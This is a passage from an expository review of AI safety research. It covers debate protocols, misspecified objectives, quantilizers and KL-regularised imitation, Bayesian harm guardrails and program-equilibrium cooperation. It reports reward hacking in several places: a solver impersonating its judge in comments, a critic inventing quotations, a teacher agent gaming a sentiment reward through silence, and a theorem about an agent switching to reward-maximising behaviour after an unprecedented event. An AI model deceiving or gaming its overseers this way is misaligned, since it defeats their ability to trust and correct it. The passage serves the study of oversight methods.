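*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes a debate in which the prover splits its claim into q parts. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. It earns points in proportion to the error if it is right about the direction, and loses points if it is wrong. The debate continues on the chosen part. Each round compares the previous estimate with the new estimates for the smaller parts, except the last round, which compares it with human judgement.

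Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover does not know which claim is false either, so it will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If it splits that range into ten in the same way, the next error will be about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

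A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. If a conclusion needs all ten parts of an argument to be true, a 10% doubt about each part may be enough to discredit it. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. If each part of a stable argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is well below the number of parts. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10, so it is not stable.

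A prover that knows the right answer but has only a fragile argument for it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one false step can invalidate them, and the paper suggests that debaters could submit mathematical claims to a proof checker instead.

The protocol covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a checkable proof, provided that the prover can split the problem stably and answer every part. Its guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate. It holds on average over many questions, and it concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds a good response to it. The estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion.

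However, the paper has a theorem about approximately optimal play, which Irving and colleagues lacked. Suppose both debaters are within α of their best achievable scores, in a game whose last round is worth up to one point. Suppose also that each condition on the problem fails for at most a share α of questions. Then the prover answers at most about 5ρ^(d+1)α of the questions wrongly, where d is the number of times it splits the problem. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this bound is 1,280α, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires α below about 0.00008. The bound is proportional to α, but its multiplier grows exponentially with d.

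The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the mistake. They and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) again has the prover split its claim into parts, but now the prover also says which parts are true. The critic first checks whether a few errors among the parts could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too fragile by an agreed measure, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate moves to that part. After an agreed number of splits, a human judges the last claim directly.

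Suppose the prover claims that most of the 99 papers on some question support a theory, and lists 66 that do. If the theory does not have a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance of finding a lie, and eleven random checks would expose at least one lie about 96% of the time. In general, if a prover says that two thirds of the papers support a claim that needs a majority, and the claim is false, a single check exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4.

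If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the theory, a single lie can change the result. The critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

The measure of fragility is called fractional block sensitivity. Each part of the argument gets a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the parts. With 66 claimed supporters, any 17 errors would overturn the majority, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 claimed supporters, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

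The critic picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false parts form a set that overturns it, so their total weight is at least 1. If the sensitivity is at most ρ, the critic therefore picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ, even without knowing which parts are false. The same reasoning applies at each split, so after d splits the human exposes the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

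| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 | 11 |

The last column matters when the prover splits its claim three times. A complete search would then have to examine 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at each split, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. About 190 debates on the same question are enough to expose it 95% of the time.

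If an honest prover has a sufficiently robust argument and can answer each part correctly, it wins every debate, whatever the critic does. An honest critic exposes any false answer with the guaranteed probability, whatever the prover does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy again, and the guarantee holds for each question separately.

| Protocol | What the critic must do | Problems covered | Kind of equilibrium |
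|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Find the false part | All of PSPACE, if the debaters are unlimited | Optimal play by both debaters |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Redo every step | Those with a complete argument that people can check and the prover can write out | Honesty is dominant |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Estimate how likely each part is to be true | Those the prover can split stably into parts it can answer | Stackelberg, on average over questions |
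| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Reject fragile arguments, otherwise choose a part at random | The same as for prover-estimator debate | Honesty is dominant on each question |

A dominant strategy can be only slightly better than the alternatives. With a sensitivity of 4 and three splits, a lying prover might win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one wins them all. If training produces a prover whose win rate is within 1/64 of the best possible, that prover could lie every time. Basing each reward on about 190 debates would make the difference much larger, but training would require many more debates.

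### Could other rules do better?

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They treat the critic and the judge as a single checker, who sees the prover's whole argument and can ask for human judgement on m questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then whatever method the checker uses, there is a set of human answers that would reverse the correct conclusion if they were different. The probability that the checker looks at any of these answers is at most m/ρ^d, so the checker would usually miss the difference.

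If one of the 50 papers in the fragile case is false, a checker that reads ten of them has a 20% chance of finding it. A checker needs at least 0.8ρ^d questions to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. With ρ = 4 and three splits (d = 3), that is 52 questions.

The lower bound also counts the questions that the critic settles by predicting human judgement. It therefore need not conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which the human checks only one step but the critic may have to predict human judgement at every step.

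The proof also assumes that each claim at the bottom of the argument depends on a different question. If all 50 papers relied on the same experiment, checking that experiment would be enough to settle the argument. The proof further assumes that the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask. A checker that understood how people reach their judgements might infer many answers from a few. In other areas of computer science, researchers have obtained much stronger protocols by using the code that produces the answers, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would work for human judgement.

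All of these theorems take human judgement as the standard of truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement among people, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, a debater can learn to exploit it.

### Experiments with language models

The best evidence that debate helps in training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model, which judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

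They then added a critic, played by the same model as the solver, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because when nobody knows the correct answers, designers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so cannot stop training at that point.

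This worked only because the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also make it harder to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge.

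In a separate test, a critic earned reward for persuading the judge of the right verdict, whether the solution was correct or incorrect. The critic improved only slowly. Another version of it had learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to convince this judge.

Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. They also report that Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, which improved the solver's accuracy but also led the critic to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

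Debate helped human judges more consistently than AI judges in experiments by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Initial accuracy was below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. A single AI adviser, assigned to defend either the true or the false statement, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

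An accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than a coin toss. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges that were not given a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

These experiments used short exchanges of arguments, not the splitting protocols, so they do not test the theorems about fragile arguments. They are relevant to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar AI judges discussed their verdicts, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In panels of different models, judges in a mistaken minority were the ones who changed their answer more often.

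## Optimising an imperfect objective while imitating trusted behaviour

Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to get its judge's approval instead of solving the problems. Designers risk the same result whenever they write down an objective, since they can rarely list everything people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that when resources are limited, a powerful optimiser can be disastrous if its objective omits even one thing people value.

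Suppose people value three goods, in amounts a, b and c, and the total value is

U = ln a + ln b + ln c, with a + b + c = 3

The logarithms mean that each good matters more when there is less of it. The best allocation is one unit of each, which gives U = 0. If the designer forgets the third good and tells the optimiser to maximise ln a + ln b, the optimiser takes resources from c and divides them equally between a and b. The table starts from a state with too much of c.

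| c | a and b | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 each | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 each | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 each | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 each | 0.80 | −3.80 |

The optimiser helps at first, but once c falls below 1 it does more harm than good, and the harm grows as the gains shrink. The last step in the table raises the stated objective by 0.06 and lowers the true value by 2.24. The stated objective can never exceed 0.81, but the true value has no lower limit.

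This goal is separable, which in Lipsey and Lancaster's setting made it safe to improve one part of an economy without considering the others. Here, separability guarantees only that the optimiser keeps a and b in the right proportion to each other. It does so at every step but still ruins the outcome by using up c.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result covers any number of goods and any objective that omits at least one of them. True value and resource use must both be continuous and increase with every good. The main condition is that, for any level of value u, the feasible states (those within the resource limit) worth at least u form a bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or bad. This condition holds exactly when every incomplete objective can be ruinous, meaning that for any u, however low, full optimisation ends with a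 true value of u or less if an omitted good can fall far enough.

The example meets this condition if we measure each good by its logarithm. If the true value were a + b + c instead, the condition would fail, and moving all of c into a and b would do no harm. How far c can fall also matters. If something stopped c from falling below 0.5, the true value would never drop below −0.25.

### Correcting the objective along the way

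If the optimiser left every omitted good exactly as it was, any gain in the stated objective would be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is hard to arrange, because there are presumably many omitted goods and the designer does not know what they all are.

Their other remedy is for a human to revise the objective at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a large amount of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the others before the human can react, so the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted goods only to increase the ones in its objective. The human then lists the goods that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between revisions, every step is an improvement until the goods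 that add the most value per unit are tied and one of them has to be left off the list.

Combining the remedies works best. The human tells the robot to trade off the goods with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot holds everything else fixed. If a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 1.5, the marginal values are 2, 1 and 0.67. Trading c for a with b fixed brings all three goods to their optimum of 1. With more goods, the process takes more steps but still converges on the best state if the value function is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

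These guarantees require the human to see the whole state of the world and know how much each good matters at the moment, including the goods that the current objective leaves out. The robot must also accept each new objective, so the remedy depends on the kind of corrigibility that the off-switch game is meant to provide.

### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Designers can also leave the objective as it is and limit how far the agent departs from behaviour they trust, such as what careful people would do in its place. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem of an imperfect objective using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

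A quantilizer uses the stated objective to rank the actions the trusted policy might take, then picks at random from the top share q, weighting each action by how often the trusted policy would take it. With q = 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If trusted traders would crash the market once in a million trades, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. In general, it multiplies the expected value of any harm by at most 1/q, however badly the objective misjudges that harm. But it optimises only weakly, since picking from the top 1% is about as selective as choosing the best of a hundred plans drawn at random.

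The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes every decision separately. With q = 10%, six decisions in a row can multiply the chance of a harmful sequence by a million. Ranking whole plans instead avoids this.

The more common method is to penalise or limit the agent's KL divergence from the trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls the trusted policy the base policy, and says that all leading language models at the time were trained this way. It also says that if a harmful outcome is impossible under the base policy, it stays impossible for any agent with a finite KL(agent, base), and that very unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely.

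Whether they do depends on the limit. The KL divergence is an average, so an agent can stay within the limit while making one rare outcome much more likely. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), so the table can compare the two methods at the same divergence from the trusted policy. It considers a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance under that policy and assumes that the stated objective strongly favours the harm. Divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

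| KL divergence | Quantilizer's share (q) | Highest chance of harm, quantilizer | Highest chance of harm, KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 90% | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 37% | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 4.6 nats | 1% | 100 in a million | 38% |

Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the limit is on total variation, which adds up the changes in probability, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under the stated objective. With a limit of 5%, it can then give a 5% chance to an action the trusted policy would never take.

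A KL limit is also weak when the objective occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the base policy has one chance in X² of producing an outcome that the objective overrates by X. An error of a million then has a one-in-a-trillion chance. An agent that raises this chance to one in a thousand gains 1,000 in expected reward, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Larger errors give more reward for less divergence. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that with such heavy-tailed errors, an agent can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy. If large errors are exponentially rare, each extra unit of false reward requires a fixed amount of divergence, so the penalty works much better. The reward models they tested seemed to have errors of this rarer kind.

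### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

So far we have assumed that the designer knows the trusted policy exactly. In practice, nobody can write down the probability that a careful person would take each possible action, so designers train a model to predict what people do and use that model as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues study how this substitution affects the guarantee.

Training a predictor on human actions makes KL(trusted, base) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent, base) small. The designer wants KL(agent, trusted) to be small, but the other two being small does not guarantee this. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances ensures that two points close to a third are close to each other.

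Suppose the people in the training data would never delete a company's backups, but the predictor gives deletion a 1% chance. KL(trusted, base) is only 0.01. An agent that deletes the backups 5% of the time has a KL(agent, base) of about 0.04, but its KL(agent, trusted) is infinite because the trusted people never delete them.

The predictor errs by leaving open an option that should be ruled out. In Thompson sampling, this kind of error wasted some choices but still let the agent gather evidence, whereas here it allows the agent to do harm. The imitator on its own would delete the backups only 1% of the time, but an agent with an objective can seek out whichever of the imitator's small errors best serves that objective.

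### Why simple surprises leave little constraint

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that better prediction need not solve this, even for an ideal predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. The proof constructs a rival to every good hypothesis about human behaviour.

A program that predicts people's actions well can be changed to predict normal human behaviour until 2030 and reward-maximising behaviour from then on. The new program is longer because it has to describe the date, the reward function and a search for a policy that earns a high reward. If these add 40 bits, its prior weight is 2^(−40), or about one trillionth, of the original's. Both programs make identical predictions before 2030, so data from before then cannot change this ratio.

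The same change works for every hypothesis the predictor considers. When 2030 arrives, the altered programs therefore hold at least about one trillionth of the total weight, and the predictor gives any sequence of reward-maximising actions at least one trillionth of the probability that the reward maximiser gives it. An agent that starts maximising reward on that day has a divergence from the base policy of at most

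KL(agent, base) ≤ 40 · ln 2 ≈ 28 nats

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies by it, which makes the bound about twice as large as necessary.)

The bound covers all the agent's later actions together, because only the switch to the new behaviour adds to the divergence. If designers allow 0.01 nats of divergence per action, the agent will have accumulated enough allowance to switch after about 2,800 actions. It can also leave its allowance unused by imitating people perfectly until the date arrives.

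Any event that has never happened before and has a short description can replace the date. With more training data, some of these events will already have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after t steps, the agent will reach another power of two by step 2t, and describing which one takes roughly log₂ log₂ t bits. That is about 3 bits after a thousand steps and only about 5 after a trillion.

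Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers of such a base policy "should *not* strive to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation". The ideal predictor learns well because it considers so many hypotheses, but for the same reason it cannot rule out strange behaviour in new situations. A predictor that considered fewer hypotheses might be a better constraint even if it predicted less accurately, though the theorem does not establish which hypotheses would be safe to drop.

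The theorem shows that the agent can get almost the highest possible reward within the limit, but not that doing so is harmful. For that claim, Cohen and colleagues rely on other arguments, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, that maximising an imperfect objective tends to lead to bad outcomes. A tight enough limit on the total divergence would also avoid the theorem's result, but the agent could then do little more than imitate. Because no real system runs Solomonoff's predictor, Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model.

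### The silent teacher

In the experiment, an AI agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been trained to follow instructions, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

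The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on each token's divergence, as companies commonly do, but could not find a level that worked. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a rewarding strategy, and a high one stopped it from learning anything. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. They trained four agents with the 10-nat limit, discarding one that had learned poorly, and three with the 20-nat limit.

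The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation.

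GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and said which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

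A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the triangle example would suggest.

They also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the allowance per token. Empty replies were about as common as before with the 10-nat budget and more common with the 20-nat budget, even though the smaller allowance per token might be expected to make the agent behave more like the base model. The paper therefore advises designers to watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

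The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a simple habit can lead an agent far from human behaviour with only a small penalty. It does not test whether near-optimal behaviour is usually simple. Silence is probably optimal here, but that isn't why it is simple. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event before changing their behaviour.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that acts only where its plausible hypotheses agree. It ranks its hypotheses by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

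Suppose there are two plausible hypotheses about an office worker. Under the first, the worker replies to an email with probability 70% and leaves it until later with probability 30%. Under the second, the worker replies with probability 50%, leaves it until later with probability 40% and deletes it with probability 10%. The imitator replies with probability 50%, leaves it until later with probability 30% and asks for help with probability 20%. It never deletes the email, because the worker never would under the first hypothesis.

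This restores the guarantee. If the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, so

KL(agent, trusted) ≤ KL(agent, imitator)

and any limit on the right-hand side also limits the left. The true hypothesis stays among those kept, at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

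The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but the decline may be slow. The theory guarantees only that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. A probability of t^(−0.34) at step t would satisfy this, and would lead to about 14,000 questions in the first million steps. A small α can also make the imitator very cautious. If describing the trusted person takes 100 bits, α must be below about 10^(−30), so the imitator has to consider extremely unlikely hypotheses.

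Nobody knows how to build even a good approximation of this imitator, so the experiment did not include one. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the plausible hypotheses, but the guarantee would then depend on the group including a model that never overstates what the trusted person would do. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

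### Using a Bayesian predictor to block harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, also leads a research programme that relies on Bayesian prediction for safety. Its predictors estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a safeguard blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A Bayesian predictor leaves a small probability on possibilities it has not ruled out. That probability permits an action in an imitator but can be a reason to refuse one in a harm predictor.

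Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this to prove bounds on the probability of harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They select plausible theories about the world by the same rule as the help-seeking imitator, then take the highest probability of harm under any of those theories. If the true theory is among them, the real probability of harm is no higher than this maximum.

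Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 2% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 9.2%. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps all three theories and the bound is 80%. With α = 0.2, it drops the third and the bound falls to 2%, which is too low if the third theory is true.

The experiment used ten simulated slot machines, and the agent chose one at each step. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. With a small α, the safeguard prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With middling values of α, it did about as well as a simpler safeguard that used the ordinary weighted average, which prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low enough. With a permitted risk of 10% per step, even perfect knowledge of the risks would not reliably prevent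 explosions, since 25 steps at that risk would cause one 93% of the time.

The paper leaves open what happens when the predictor only approximates these bounds. An agent that proposes many actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the predictor underestimates, just as an agent with a KL penalty can exploit an imitator's errors.

### Does a better approximation bring more safety?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expand this idea into a design called Scientist AI, which explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. They say more computing power would make it safer and more accurate, because more computation brings the system closer to the single best solution to its training objective, which is the correct conditional probabilities. They argue that in current AI agents, by contrast,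 more capability tends to make misalignment more dangerous.

This is close to the Approximation Thesis, and most of its support concerns the limit of unlimited computation. A guarantee that holds in that limit does not show that each increase in computation makes the system safer. More computation also cannot supply missing evidence, so if the data contain no information about a hazard, even the correct conditional probabilities may understate it.

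*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses predictors that have not reached the limit. The proposed design has two main safeguards during training. First, the data is labelled by source. If a company says that its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and treats the product's actual safety as a separate question. This should discourage the predictor from repeating what people say or adopting the goals they express. Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor has no direct incentive to steer events.

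They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind a safeguard, it would cause a specified harm with more than some acceptable probability. Their theorem states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

The definition of R groups the possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small.

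Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, if a harmful plan could succeed only when the predictor understated the risk on 40 separate questions, and each understatement had an independent probability of one half, R would be about one in a trillion. Even if C were a million, the bound would be below one in a million. But the errors may not be independent, because a single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could affect all 40 answers. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, but they do not measure R or C for a real system.

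The bound is the same at every stage of training, so it supports a weaker claim than the one from 2025. It implies that a predictor is unlikely to be dangerous at any stage, but not that it becomes safer as it approaches the ideal.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because the two results concern different dangers. Bengio and colleagues ask whether the predictor will develop goals, while Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when something with goals exploits a predictor that has none. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves out adversarial questions, the safety of agents built around the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. It also leaves out errors caused by too little data or computation. These omissions may matter little if a designer uses the predictor only to answer scientists' questions. If the predictor checks a capable agent's proposals, the agent's search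 for weak points is one of the main threats the safeguard must withstand.

The programme now has an organisation and a detailed specification, but no published system meets that specification. Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal organisation with $40 million in philanthropic funding, in June 2025 to build such a system. The 2026 paper states what data labelling must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, before an agent could install a software patch, the predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and other controls that do not fully depend on the predictor would supplement its assessment.

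## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Several of the guarantees above weaken or fail when an agent has limited computation, but a theorem about cooperation still holds if the agents can search for long enough.

In the theorem, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A program therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other program does.

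In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium if each program can read the other's source code before choosing. His program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Against CliqueBot, an exact copy earns 2 and any other program earns at most 1, so neither player gains by submitting something else. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs by even one space.

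*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof can use axioms of arithmetic because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

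### Why two ideal FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with their code, so the outcome is not obvious.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the question. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement X is true whenever X is provable in that system, then the system can prove X.

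Let X be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If X has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The FairBots' proof system can prove this implication from their code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X, so both FairBots cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For the FairBots, let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate."

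1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove what S says. It can also prove that S has a proof, by checking the proof. Together, these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is such a proof, the FairBots will find it and cooperate. So if S has a proof, both FairBots cooperate.
3. That is exactly what S says, so steps 1 and 2 amount to a proof of S.
4. S therefore has a proof, and by step 2 both FairBots cooperate.

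The argument depends on what the programs do, not how their code is written. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems.

### Limited search

The ideal FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs. A FairBot that could run would have to stop after checking every proof of up to k characters, and defect if it had found nothing. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe asking about 100 computer science students and faculty what two such programs would do. Around 95% guessed that both programs would reach the limit without finding a proof, and defect.

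There is good reason to expect this, because step 2 no longer works as it stands. A limited FairBot finds a proof only if the proof has at most k characters. The proof of cooperation in step 1 is longer than the proof of S it starts from, so it might always be slightly too long.

Andrew Critch proved that it eventually fits. His result first appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and the journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and write □ₙ(p) for "p has a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the system can prove that

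□_f(k)(p[k]) → p[k], for every k above some k₁

where f is an increasing, computable function that exceeds some fixed multiple of log k once k is large. Then there is a threshold k₂ such that the system can prove p[k] for every k above k₂. (This simple condition on f assumes that the cost of expanding and checking a proof is proportional to its length.)

FairBot meets the condition. Let p[k] be the statement that a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true.

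The logarithm appears because any proof about a particular limit has to contain that limit, and a number k has about log k digits. A single general proof covers every limit above the threshold, and applying it to a particular limit takes little more than inserting the number. If the general proof has a million characters, the version for a limit of ten million is hardly any longer, so a FairBot with that limit can find it.

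Programs can also cooperate without being identical. Roughly, a FairBot with a large enough limit cooperates with any program that cooperates whenever that program can easily verify its opponent's cooperation. Critch and colleagues also describe a random version, which cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The probability that two copies of this version both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

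A similar program does worse when its proof-length limit is raised. It cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, two copies cooperate because no useful proof is that short. With a large enough limit, Critch's theorem applies to defection. Each copy proves that the other will defect, so both defect, and the extra computation has lowered their payoff from 2 to 1.

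It is also unclear whether every ideal program of this kind has a limited counterpart. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect against such a program because it would find no proof that the program cooperates. But FairBot's proof system cannot prove that no such proof exists, so PrudentBot uses a stronger system for this second test. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to limited programs, but eight years later Critch and colleagues listed a limited PrudentBot as an open problem.

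### What the search costs

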